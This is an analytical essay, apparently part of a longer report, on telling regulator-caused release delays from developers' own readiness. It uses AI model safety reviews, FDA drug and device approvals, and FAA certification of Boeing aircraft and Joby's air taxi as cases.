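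The analyst needs many releases before and after the change, but there are few frontier models. A developer that releases one every four months provides three observations a year, and the time it takes to repair safeguards can vary by weeks, so a six-day effect would be easy to miss. The White House's request that developers withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute was a change of this kind, but it apparently didn't last long enough to provide useful data.

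Other events can coincide with the change in review time. A reviewer may hire staff because submissions have surged, and companies that expect faster reviews may hold products back until those reviews begin. Developers that had paced their work to a 40-day review may also need a release or two to speed up, so comparing only the first releases would understate how much the longer review had delayed them.

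### Bunching at deadlines

Suppose a reviewer has 30 days for each model and 20 of its last 25 reviews ended on day 28, 29 or 30. Tests of different models are unlikely to take nearly the same time, so the deadline probably determines how long the reviews take. A shorter deadline might then produce faster reviews, though possibly with less testing. To find out, an analyst could check whether models cleared in the last three days had more problems after release than models cleared earlier.

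If the review clock stops while the developer answers a question, a reviewer that is running late can gain time by sending one just before the deadline. The wait will then appear in the log as the developer's. A cluster of late questions, especially ones the reviewer could have asked in the first week, suggests that the reviewer caused the delay.

Developers have deadlines of their own, such as a conference or a rival's launch. When several companies launch at once, they may be watching each other, or the same office may have cleared their models together. The launches by Anthropic and OpenAI on 22 September 2026 fit either explanation. Launches close together show what date people were aiming for, but that doesn't establish that a release was waiting for the review.

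### What the two sides say

Statements are often the only evidence available, and each side makes them with its own interests in mind. In the floodlight dispute, Essex ultimately blamed the government for 316 days of delay, and the government admitted to 123. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals attributed 245 days to the government. Before that ruling, 123 was the safest figure to rely on, because the government had to pay for any delay it admitted.

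Those interests are easy to identify in construction contracts. Hoshino and colleagues observe that each side has a strong incentive to claim concurrent delay when it would otherwise owe money, because concurrency usually means that neither side pays the other. AI companies have more mixed motives. A company has reason to blame the reviewer if it opposes compulsory testing, but reason to call the same delay its own decision if it depends on the government's goodwill or wants a reputation for caution. A reviewer may deny having a queue to avoid criticism, or complain of one to get a larger budget.

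An admission is credible only if making it hurts the speaker in some way. Anthropic's six-week delay postponed revenue, but announcing it also advertised the company's caution. The announcement is still more useful than most such statements because it came before the release and gave a specific reason, which later evidence could contradict. An explanation that appears only after a release has slipped deserves less trust.

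### What the official dates leave out

A reviewer can shorten its recorded review time by starting the count late. Suppose it receives a model on day 20, declares the submission complete on day 32 and finishes on day 46. Its records may show a 14-day review, although the developer waited 26 days. Restarting the count after each rejected submission has a similar effect. The count should start when the reviewer could first use the model, which the developer's access logs should show.

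Some of the work can also happen in talks before submission. If the two sides spend six weeks agreeing on tests and the formal review then takes 10 days, the review looks fast. The talks may have saved time by preventing a rejection, or the reviewer may have done most of its work during them. An analyst needs the date of first contact and a record of what each side did next. Any days when the reviewer was already running tests count as review time.

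Review records include only submitted models. Suppose developers plan ten models and abandon two because they expect a long review. If the other eight come out three days late on average, the rule looks mild in the records because they omit the two abandoned models. A developer might also weaken a model to keep it below the review threshold. Board minutes and cancelled chip orders might reveal such cases, but a developer can always claim afterwards that it would have released a model under a different rule.

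The easiest mistake is to count time spent meeting the government's requirements as part of the developer's readiness. The contractor Essex spent 70 days preparing drawing corrections that the government had requested, but its own claim for costs put the engineering work at 60 hours. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals calculated that the work should have taken 13 calendar days, and attributed those days to the government and the other 57 to Essex. Staff hours and computing logs could be used to make the same calculation for an AI model. The best available guide to which tests a developer would have run anyway is what it did before the rule, or what it does with models the rule doesn't cover.

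### A checklist

An analyst investigating a particular release can take these steps in order:

1. Decide which release is in question, since access for trusted partners and public launch can have different causes of delay.
2. Find the dates of first contact, first usable access, the end of the review and the release. Don't rely on the reviewer's official clock for the start.
3. List every period when one side was waiting for the other, with the reason, and check for questions sent just before a deadline.
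4. Measure the gap between the end of the review and the launch. If it is long, find out which of the remaining tasks had to wait for the result.
5. Establish when the developer was ready, using test results, chip allocations and other records from before the dispute.
6. Estimate when it would have been ready without the rule, by taking out requirement time and any slowing down that the evidence supports.
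7. Recalculate the release date without the review, then without the developer's own delay, then without both. If removing either alone saves less than removing both, report the overlap as concurrent delay.
8. Compare the result with releases in other countries and with releases before and after any change in the review.
9. Read the parties' statements last, and give most weight to those that were early, specific and costly to the speaker.
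10. Look for products that developers abandoned or altered to avoid the review, and report them separately from the days of delay.
11. Give a range of days if the dates are uncertain. If nobody can establish when the developer was ready, record the cause as unknown.

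## Drugs and medical devices: the FDA's days and the company's days

Companies can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the agency's records of submissions and approvals go back decades. For medical devices, the FDA also counts the days it spends on a review separately from the days the company spends. These records can show how often a review held up a finished product. They are less useful for identifying which tests a company ran only because the rules required them.

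### From first trial to approval

Before testing a new drug in people, a company sends the FDA its animal results and trial plans. It can start the first trial 30 days later unless the FDA stops it, according to *How Compounding Pharmacies Fill Critical Gaps in Pediatric Drug Development Processes*, so a slow reviewer can't delay the trial further just by not responding. Trials usually have three phases. Phase I tests safety and dosage in a small group, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

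The company then submits the results, the proposed label and details of how it will make the drug. The FDA spends up to 60 days checking that the file is complete enough to review. Its goal is to finish the review in ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. For most wholly new drugs, the count starts after the 60-day check, so the company waits about 12 months for a standard review and eight for a priority one. Priority review is mainly for drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition.

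If the FDA can't approve the application as it stands, it sends a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. Most concern safety, effectiveness or manufacturing, according to the FDA. If the company fixes them and resubmits, the FDA aims to complete another review in two or six months, depending on how much new material there is.

Trials take much longer than reviews. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) covers 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. Drugs that used none of the agency's programmes to speed up development took a median of 7.2 years from the request to start human trials to submission for approval, and 8.3 years to approval. For drugs that used at least one programme, the medians were 6.0 and 7.0 years. The time from submission to approval was therefore roughly a seventh or an eighth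 of the total. The averages for 2011 to 2020 in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* are similar, with 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years for the three trial phases and 1.3 years for the regulatory process.

That last year can delay a drug by a full year, because the FDA usually gets the complete file only after the last trial has ended, much like the late handover in the earlier AI example. If the factory is ready by then, every day of review delays the drug by a day. The FDA lets some companies submit finished parts of the file early, which it calls rolling review, so that reviewers can start sooner.

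The years of trials are harder to classify. Even if the law didn't require trials, a company would run some to find out whether its drug works and to persuade doctors to prescribe it. But until 1962 US law required proof only that a drug was safe, and companies sold many drugs without good evidence that they worked. Some of today's trial years are therefore requirement time, but approval records don't show how many.

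### More reviewers, faster approvals

The best evidence that reviews delayed drugs comes from a change in 1992. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies for reviews, starting at $100,000 for an application with clinical data. In return, the agency took on goals for acting on 90% of applications, within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones. Congress renewed the law in 1997 and 2002, and the standard goal later fell to ten months. Annual fee income rose from $28.5 million in 1993 to $149.1 million in 2002, according to Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*. They measured the time from submission to approval, in months:

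| Period | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–92 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| First five years of fees (1992–97) | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| Next five years (1997–2002) | 16.1 | 12.3 |

Approval times were already falling before the law, so a simple comparison of before and after would give it too much credit. Berndt and colleagues estimated the earlier trend at 1.7% a year. After allowing for priority status, type of disease and some other differences between drugs, they credited the law, under which companies paid fees, with a further fall of about 7.6% a year up to 1997 and 3.6% a year after that. They estimated that without the law, approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. The actual 2002 figure was 14.2 months, so the law accounted for 6.2 of the ten months saved.

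This estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued. It also includes the effect of anything else that sped up approvals after 1992, unless the other variables captured it. Still, such a large fall would be hard to explain if companies had caused most of the delay. When reviews got faster, drugs reached the market sooner, so many of the earlier approvals must have been regulator-limited.

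The law brought both money and deadlines, and Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tried to separate their effects. They studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, and found that each additional 100 FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. The amount of staff funding seemed to matter much more than its source. With staffing at its 1980 level, approvals would still have taken about 24 months, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). Carpenter said the effect of hiring was visible several years before the law, and that the team found no other effect of the law.

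The two results are fairly consistent. Berndt and colleagues measured the whole law's effect, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest that it worked by paying for reviewers. Failing to find a separate effect of deadlines doesn't prove that deadlines had none, but it suggests that a deadline without more staff would have saved less time.

Approvals have since become faster still. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) found a median of 26.6 months from submission to approval before the 1992 law and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. A change in the mix of drugs may explain part of the later fall. The share that used at least one faster route or special designation rose from about half to 74% after 2012, partly because Congress had loosened the criteria.

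The FDA could also meet its goals without approving many drugs on time. In the first five years of fees, it approved 14% of standard drugs within 12 months and 22% of priority drugs within six, according to Berndt and colleagues. One drug in ten took more than 42 months. The goals were for the FDA to "review and act on" an application, and a letter listing deficiencies counts as acting. The rest of the time went to companies fixing the deficiencies and the FDA reviewing the applications again, which a report on whether the FDA met its first goal leaves out.

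### Deadlines and safety

Faster reviews could increase the number of unsafe drugs approved. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that after the 1992 law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a later boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Such problems are rare, so these estimates were very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

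FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, and the researchers reran their analysis with corrections. Even with perfect data, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because the FDA may approve easy cases well before the deadline and spend all the available time on drugs with safety concerns. Drugs approved at the last minute would then have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. Reviewers do seem to feel pressure from the deadlines, however, and some told the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that the six-month priority goal caused the most pressure.

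Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, looked at all approved drugs and found no significant change in withdrawals after the 1992 law. About 2 to 3% left the market both before and after the law, and they left no faster after it. This is reassuring about the law as a whole, but the average could hide a small increase among drugs approved close to the deadline. Withdrawals also don't measure harm from drugs that stay on sale.

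*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, a later paper by the same group (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), valued faster access at $14 billion to $31 billion, which it converted to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. It estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the law and companies later withdrew. The group meant this as an extreme upper limit, since it attributes every withdrawal to the law and assumes that none of the withdrawn drugs helped anyone. Critics have since argued that the limit is too low, because studies of the painkiller Vioxx, withdrawn after it was linked to heart attacks, imply greater losses.

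The estimated benefit also depends on the value placed on a year of life. Both ends of the range use $100,000, but the 2005 version of the paper considered values of up to $300,000. At $300,000, the same money equals only 47,000 to 103,000 years, and the lower figure is less than the 56,000 years of possible harm. Faster review probably did more good than harm, but by a smaller margin than the published range suggests.

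### Separate counts for devices

Most devices that need FDA review go through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective. In both processes, the FDA's clock stops while an application is on hold waiting for the company, and the agency's reports list that time as "industry days".

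The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives the split between FDA days and company days up to 30 June 2026. The table uses applications from fiscal year 2024, because the FDA had decided nearly all of them by then. For later years, the slowest applications are often still undecided, which makes the companies look faster than they are. The premarket approval figures exclude the few applications that went to an outside panel.

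| | FDA days | Company days | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), average | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| 510(k), 20th percentile | 57 | 0 | 58 |
| 510(k), 80th percentile | 90 | 157 | 243 |
| Premarket approval, average | 171 | 149 | 320 |
| Premarket approval, 20th percentile | 175 | 13 | 196 |
| Premarket approval, 80th percentile | 180 | 340 | 463 |

On average, the FDA had the application for slightly more than half the time, but the companies accounted for most of the difference between quick and slow decisions. FDA days for a 510(k) rose from 57 at the 20th percentile to 90 at the 80th, while company days rose from zero to 157. (FDA days and company days are ranked separately, so they don't add up to the total time at each percentile.) When a device takes eight months instead of two, the time the company spent on its own answers is probably the main reason.

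The FDA's own review time clusters tightly around its goals of 90 days for a 510(k) and 180 days for premarket approval. At least 60% of premarket approval decisions came between days 175 and 180. This suggests that the goal determined when many of these reviews ended.

The FDA also has a goal for its first substantive response, which is often a request for more information. For a 510(k), the goal is 60 days, and in about 60% of cases the response came on day 57 or later. For premarket approval, the goal is 90 days, and in about 80% of cases the response came on day 88 or later. If reviewers asked their main questions in the first month, the company could prepare its answers while they worked on the rest of the file. The company would need just as many days, but more of them would overlap with the FDA's, so the device would come out sooner. Some of the delay recorded as the company's therefore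 depends on when the reviewer asks.

The two clocks also leave out the time between the FDA turning away an application at its first check and accepting a corrected version. In fiscal 2023, it turned away 21% of 510(k) applications at that check. The share fell to 5% in fiscal 2024, when an electronic template with built-in prompts became mandatory. The template also replaced the old check with a simpler technical screening, so it's unclear how much the applications improved.

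The FDA and the industry share a goal for total time, which counts both the FDA's days and the company's. By September 2025 the FDA could assess 15 of its review goals for fiscal 2024, and it had met all of them except the shared goal for 510(k) applications. A reviewer can therefore meet nearly all the goals for its own review time while products still come out later than planned.

More recent averages are longer, but they don't separate the FDA's days from the companies' days, so they don't show which side slowed down. MedTech Dive (2026) reported analysts' figures showing that a 510(k) took about 156 days in the first half of 2026, about a week longer than in 2025. Premarket approval took 599 days, up from 402, though a few very slow cases among only 23 devices caused much of the rise. MedTech Dive also reported that a draft agreement would lower the shared 510(k) goal from 128 days to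 112 between 2028 and 2032.

### Why applications fail the first time

A long wait for a drug may also mean that the first application wasn't good enough. FDA researchers counted such failures among 302 wholly new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012 (Sacks and colleagues, *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, 2014). The FDA approved half at the first attempt. It later approved 71 of the other 151, with a median delay of 435 days after the first failure, which is longer than a standard review. About a third of the drugs it eventually approved therefore needed more than one attempt.

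Of the 151 failures, 32% had problems with effectiveness, 26% with safety, 27% with both, and only 15% with manufacturing or labelling alone, according to the summary by IntuitionLabs (2026). The first batch of response letters that the FDA published, in July 2025, seemed to show the opposite. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025) reported that 150 of the 202 letters, which dated from 2020 to 2024, involved quality or manufacturing problems.

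The two counts classify letters differently. A letter that lists both a weak trial and a dirty factory belongs among the 150, but the older study would have put it under effectiveness. The first batch also covered only drugs the FDA later approved, as RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, pointed out. A company can repair a factory but often can't rescue a drug that doesn't work, so a sample of drugs that were eventually approved will overrepresent manufacturing problems. This makes the 74% figure a poor guide to why drugs fail in general.

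The FDA said it had since added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly. It stopped publishing letters in April 2026 after a formal petition and resumed in July. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* reported that many letters have large parts blacked out. These redactions make it difficult to judge how serious a deficiency was.

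A safety or effectiveness failure usually means the company wasn't ready, at least by the legal standard. Manufacturing failures are more ambiguous. In 2026 the FDA turned down a wrinkle treatment from the Swiss company Galderma because of problems at its factory. The product already had approval in 33 markets, and Galderma said none of the FDA's concerns were about safety or effectiveness, according to PharmaVoice. Galderma was evidently ready to sell the product, since it already sold it elsewhere. The time it spends on repairs for the FDA is therefore mostly requirement time, unless it would have made the same repairs anyway. The requirement may still be a good one, because the other regulators may have missed a real problem.

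Factory problems can also delay a company that has little control over them. They were the most common deficiency in the growing number of response letters for biologics (drugs made from living cells), according to an FDA analysis described in Citeline's *Facility Deficiencies Drive Rising CRL Rates For CDER Biologics*. Many companies hire contract manufacturers that make several products at one site. The FDA often inspects such a site for one product at a time, which contributes to the problem.

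### Removing the reviewer

The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets patients with life-threatening illnesses ask a company for an unapproved drug without applying to the FDA. They must have run out of approved treatments and be unable to join a trial, and the drug must have completed phase I. If the need for FDA permission had been keeping such drugs from these patients, the Act should have given many more of them access. An older route, expanded access, does require permission, but the FDA grants about 99% of requests and can do so by telephone in an emergency.

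Under either route the company can refuse. It may have few spare doses, or worry that a death outside its trials will complicate its application. Companies have supplied very few drugs under the 2018 law, and expanded access remains the main route. FDA review was rarely the main obstacle, so removing it made little difference. This doesn't apply to ordinary sales, because a company earns much more from an approved drug and has a strong reason to launch it quickly.

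### Three weeks for a vaccine

The first Covid vaccine in the United States shows how short a review can be when both sides hurry. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial on 27 July 2020, announced strong results on 9 November and applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November. The FDA granted it on 11 December, so the review took 21 of the 137 days from the start of the trial to authorisation. Pfizer had already made doses at its own risk and began shipping them within two days of authorisation, so the launch was regulator-limited.

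Britain authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States did. The British regulator had been reviewing data as they arrived, and it relied more on the company's own analysis, while the FDA reanalysed the raw data. If the FDA had matched the British timetable, the first American injections would probably have come about nine days earlier, with less independent checking.

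Some of the time also went to meeting an FDA requirement. In October the FDA had asked for a median of two months of safety data after the final dose, and Pfizer reached that point in mid-November. The requirement can account for at most 11 days between the results and the application, and fewer if Pfizer needed some of them to finish the file. The first release depended on the FDA, but most Americans still waited months after it because manufacturers hadn't made enough doses.

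### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a trial programme in which it promises a decision on selected drugs in one or two months, according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. To qualify, a drug must serve a national priority such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA’s Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program* puts the standard wait at 10 to 12 months, so the programme appears to shorten it by 8 to 11 months.

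But the one or two months begin only when the company has filed a complete application, and the FDA can extend them if it finds gaps or manufacturing violations. In February 2026 the agency described a stage of about 60 days before submission, then a filing check of 14 to 21 days and a review of 30 to 60 days. Together these take 104 to 141 days, well below the eight months of a normal priority review, and the eight months don't include the talks that other companies also have with the FDA before they submit. The saving is probably several months, but the published dates don't allow an exact figure.

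The FDA listed nine approvals under the programme between 9 December 2025 and 17 July 2026. The first four included domestic production of an antibiotic and a higher dose of semaglutide, a drug already on the market. The fifth, in April, was the first wholly new molecule. Reviews of existing products are weak evidence of how quickly the FDA can review unfamiliar ones.

By June 2026 the FDA had given vouchers to 22 drugs, according to the consumer group CSPI (2026). The agency's list shows only three awards after December 2025. If the list is complete, at least ten drugs had held a voucher for almost seven months by mid-July without being approved. A two-month review can't account for that wait. Some reviews may have overrun or ended in refusal, but the simplest explanation is that many companies hadn't finished their trials or applications, and faster review won't help them until they do.

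The programme is also a weak experiment because the FDA didn't choose the drugs at random. CSPI found that ten of the 22 belong to companies that had made drug-pricing deals with the White House. Congress has asked how the selection works, but several of its questions have gone unanswered, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. If the FDA picks companies with strong applications or political support, their review times won't predict how long other drugs would take in the same programme.

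### Classifying the days

For a drug approved on its first submission, the year between submission and approval is mostly review time, and much of it delays the launch. The years before submission combine readiness time and requirement time. If a drug has 7.2 years of trials and a 12-month review, halving the review would bring it out six months sooner, and so would shortening the trials by 7%. Speeding up review has been easier, because Congress could fund more staff, while shorter trials would usually mean less evidence.

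The company's readiness more often sets the release date for drugs that fail their first FDA review, because half of the failed applications that Sacks and colleagues studied had still not been approved when the study ended. For the rest, the median delay of 435 days includes both the company's time fixing problems and the FDA's second review, so it doesn't show how long each took.

Device records come closest to separating readiness from requirement time, but their "industry days" still include both. A company may spend 69 days finding a fault that it would have wanted to fix anyway, which is readiness, or running a test that only the FDA wanted, which is requirement time.

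## Aircraft and rockets: approval of designs that are still changing

A drug's formula is usually final by the time a company applies to sell the drug, but an aircraft's design can keep changing until shortly before approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs and licenses rocket launches in the United States, starts checking the design years earlier. This lets the agency and the manufacturer work in parallel, but a late change can make finished checks out of date.

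### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which covers a design rather than a single aircraft. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. It normally consists of the rules in force when the manufacturer applied, plus special conditions for new features that those rules don't cover. An application for a large airliner expires after five years, so a manufacturer that needs longer may have to meet newer rules.

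The manufacturer and the FAA then agree on how to show compliance with each rule, such as by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The manufacturer writes these methods into a project-specific certification plan, according to Aero Corner's *What is an FAA Type Certificate?* A manufacturer that tests before the FAA has accepted its method may have to test again.

During testing, FAA inspectors check that each prototype matches its drawings, because a test of a part built differently proves little about the design. The FAA then issues a Type Inspection Authorization, which allows official flight tests to begin. The manufacturer has usually flown many tests of its own by then, but it needs the authorisation before it can fly "for credit" towards the certificate. For a complicated aircraft, the FAA may grant it in phases. Finally, the manufacturer completes documents such as the flight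 manual and certifies that the design complies, and the FAA holds a final board meeting before issuing the certificate, according to FAA's *How it Works*.

The regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces requires the applicant to show compliance with every rule and tell the FAA how it has done so. The FAA can't make a finding until it receives that evidence, and the manufacturer often has to wait for the FAA's response before taking its next step.

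This back-and-forth makes the total duration a poor guide to who was slow. Suppose a manufacturer submits a test report on day 60. The FAA takes 30 days to ask for another test, the manufacturer takes 50 days to run it, and the FAA accepts the result 20 days later. Another manufacturer submits a complete report on day 60, and the FAA takes 100 days to accept it. The FAA accepts both on day 160, but it had the first for 50 days and the second for 100. A real programme has many such exchanges, often at the same time, so even a complete log would not show which of them were on the critical path.

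### Company staff who check for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to make every compliance finding itself, and US law lets it delegate the work. Some Boeing employees, for example, check designs on the FAA's behalf. GAMA's *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification Third Edition* describes a planned transition to "progressively less direct involvement" by the FAA in a company's compliance work.

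Delegation probably shortens queues, since the company can add checkers when it needs them. But it also makes some of the review look like the company's own work. If a company employee spends 20 days on a check that an FAA engineer would otherwise have done, the FAA's review time can fall without the aircraft arriving any sooner.

The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a design changes after the FAA has seen it. The aircraft had a flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis for the FAA gave a limit of 0.6 degrees, but MCAS on the delivered aircraft could move that part 2.5 degrees each time it activated. Boeing had raised the limit after flight tests, and several FAA engineers didn't know. The change added no visible review time because the FAA engineers didn't repeat the assessment.

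Two MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after MCAS activated on false readings, killing 346 people. Congress tightened the law in 2020. The FAA also overhauled how it certifies Boeing aircraft, as ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) reported.

### The Boeing 737-7

The smallest MAX, the 737-7, first flew on 16 March 2018, and the FAA certified it on 3 August 2026. The FAA attributed the eight years to additional testing, design changes and an extensive review. Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's airliner business, mentioned technical challenges, the pandemic and "the transition to new certification processes". The two accounts are compatible, but neither the FAA nor Pope said how many days any cause added.

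Part of the 737-7's delay came from its engine anti-ice system, which could overheat and damage the front of the engine housing if pilots left it on in dry air. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 had the same flaw, and the FAA let them keep flying with instructions to limit the system's use. In late 2023 Boeing asked for an exemption, lasting until the end of May 2026, that would have let the 737-7 enter service on similar terms while the company developed a permanent fix. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight. Boeing came under pressure from Congress over the exemption and withdrew its request later that month, so it had to finish the redesign before certification.

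Boeing would have redesigned the system with or without an exemption, so most of the engineering time can't be attributed to the requirement. The requirement caused a delay because Boeing had to finish the redesign before certification. With an exemption, the 737-7 might have entered service up to two and a half years earlier, though probably less, because Boeing had other work to complete. The FAA also required new flight-control software and better cockpit alerts, which addressed recommendations from US accident investigators, according to Reuters' *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* (2026). The exemption Boeing wanted would have expired two months before the aircraft was certified, so either Boeing underestimated how long the fix would take or the approval took longer than it expected.

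*EIGHT years later* (Corry, 2026) reports that about 30 finished 737-7s were waiting for delivery when the approval came. The certificate, not production, was therefore holding up the first deliveries. That makes the launch regulator-limited, but it doesn't show that the FAA was slow. The aircraft would also have been parked if the FAA had answered every submission within a day and Boeing had spent the years on the anti-ice system.

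### The Boeing 737-10

The target date for the 737-10, the largest MAX, slipped several times in six years, mainly because of supply problems, the aftermath of the crashes and the anti-ice system, according to Vasile (2026), in *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming 'Very Soon,' Boeing CEO Says*. By mid-September 2026 the flight tests were over. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company had three documents or other items left to deliver, and that the FAA had much more paperwork to review than for the 737-7. "All the real work is done now," he said. At that point, the certification date probably depended mainly on how long the FAA took to review the paperwork.

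On 26 September, Boeing disclosed a software fault that could stop pilots from using automated guidance in one kind of landing. Two days later, the FAA said it would not certify the 737-10 until the fault was resolved, and Boeing's shares fell 6.9% that day, according to The Straits Times' *US aviation authority delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software issue* (2026).

The hold was short. By 2 October, about four days after the hold was announced, the FAA had found that the fault was not a safety hazard (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*). Its reason was that pilots stay in control of the aircraft when the problem occurs (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). Certification followed 18 days later, on 20 October. If FAA staff kept reading the other documents during the hold, the fault may not have delayed certification at all.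 If all other work stopped, it delayed certification by about four days, plus any time that specialists lost to the extra work. Some investors expected a long delay, but the review of the fault could have had very little effect on the date.

The 737-10 was also not ready for delivery when the FAA certified it. Boeing (2026) expected deliveries "in the coming months", and Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, reported that they would begin in 2027, at least ten weeks after certification. Boeing had already started building production aircraft. Unless Boeing needed the certificate to begin the remaining work, the FAA could have taken several more weeks without delaying the first delivery. For a company with 30 finished aircraft in storage, each of those weeks would have delayed deliveries.

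The 737-10 is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). It has an enhanced system for measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air, the measurement that went wrong in both crashes. Boeing had to install the system before certification, while airlines have until October 2029 to update MAX aircraft already in service. As with the anti-ice system, the same safety improvement delays a new product more than an existing one, because the existing one can keep operating during the upgrade.

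### The Boeing 777X

Boeing's 777X, a large twin-engined airliner, first flew in January 2020, and its first version still had no certificate in late November 2026. Boeing asked early for permission to start official flight tests. The FAA refused in May 2021, in a letter later reported by Reuters. The FAA judged the design and supporting data too immature, and mentioned a December 2020 test flight in which the nose pitched without a command from the pilots. It gave its first authorisation in July 2024.

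The FAA's point was that it couldn't usefully start its review, so that three-year interval wasn't three years of review. Faults also kept appearing after official tests began. In August 2024 Boeing stopped flying its test aircraft after finding damage to a part that attaches the engine to the wing, and didn't resume until January 2025. In autumn 2025 Ortberg said the aircraft had no new technical problem but that certification was behind schedule, partly because the FAA was taking longer than planned to authorise further tests. By his account, the delay now came from the approvals rather than the aircraft, although the approvals had become stricter because of Boeing's earlier record.

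In February 2026, GE Aerospace disclosed that a seal in the engine it supplies to Boeing might wear out early. It found the cause by April and began shipping engines with a redesigned seal in the third quarter. The redesign needs its own FAA approval.

Boeing and GE described the effect differently at the same conference in September. Ortberg said the 777X couldn't start its tests for ETOPS, the standards for flying twin-engined aircraft far from an airport, until the certification plan for the seal was complete. He added that GE had to do more testing than planned. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reported that GE's finance chief, Rahul Ghai, said the next day that Boeing could use the old seal for the current certification work, including the approvals needed before the ETOPS tests. Both statements can be true if the FAA will accept tests with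 the old seal but first wants an agreed plan for the new one. In that case, the FAA won't authorise the tests until it has the plan, and the plan depends on GE's results. A log that recorded only "awaiting FAA authorisation" would attribute the wait for GE's results to the FAA.

In June, Ortberg expected the ETOPS tests not to affect deliveries, according to Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing*, and in September he still expected deliveries in 2027. On 27 October he said the FAA still hadn't authorised Boeing to complete the 777X certification flights, according to *波音首席执行官表示：仍未获得美国联邦航空管理局（FAA）授权完成777X飞行测试认证*, from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026). By November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for yet another delay, and Boeing, GE and the FAA all declined to talk. Ortberg's June forecast assumed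 slack in the test schedule, which has shrunk with each month the tests haven't started.

### Joby's two percentages

Joby Aviation, a California company developing an electric air taxi that takes off vertically, is unusual in publishing separate figures for its own progress and the FAA's. In May 2025 it told shareholders that it had completed 62% of its work in the fourth of five certification stages, and that the FAA had completed 43% of its own. Three months later the figures were about 70% and just over 50%.

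The FAA's figure will normally be lower than Joby's because the FAA can't accept a report that Joby hasn't written, so a lower figure alone doesn't show that the FAA was behind. The gap measures work that Joby has counted as done and the FAA hasn't yet accepted. In May the gap was 19 points, and the FAA's figure was rising by roughly eight points a quarter. If every percentage point represents the same amount of work, dividing the gap by that rate gives an average of about seven months between submission and acceptance. Those seven months include waiting in the FAA's queue, the review itself and any time Joby spent correcting rejected reports, and the percentages don't show how long each took.

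Changes in the gap between the work Joby has submitted and the work the FAA has accepted are more informative than the gap's size. If the gap keeps widening, the FAA is accepting work more slowly than Joby submits it, either because reviewers are slow or because the submissions are poor. If it closes to almost nothing, the FAA is probably waiting for Joby. In the summer of 2025 it stayed roughly constant, which fits either explanation.

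The figures were also a poor guide to how much time remained. In July 2026, almost a year after reporting 70%, Joby still had "a finite amount of work" to finish before flight tests for credit could begin, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*. In November, *Joby Is Still Down 56% in 2026* (Moadel, 2026), an article for investors, described Joby's certification as entering the final stretch. The remaining 30% evidently included some of the slowest work, or work that had to wait until everything else was done.

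### Launch licences and the 180-day limit

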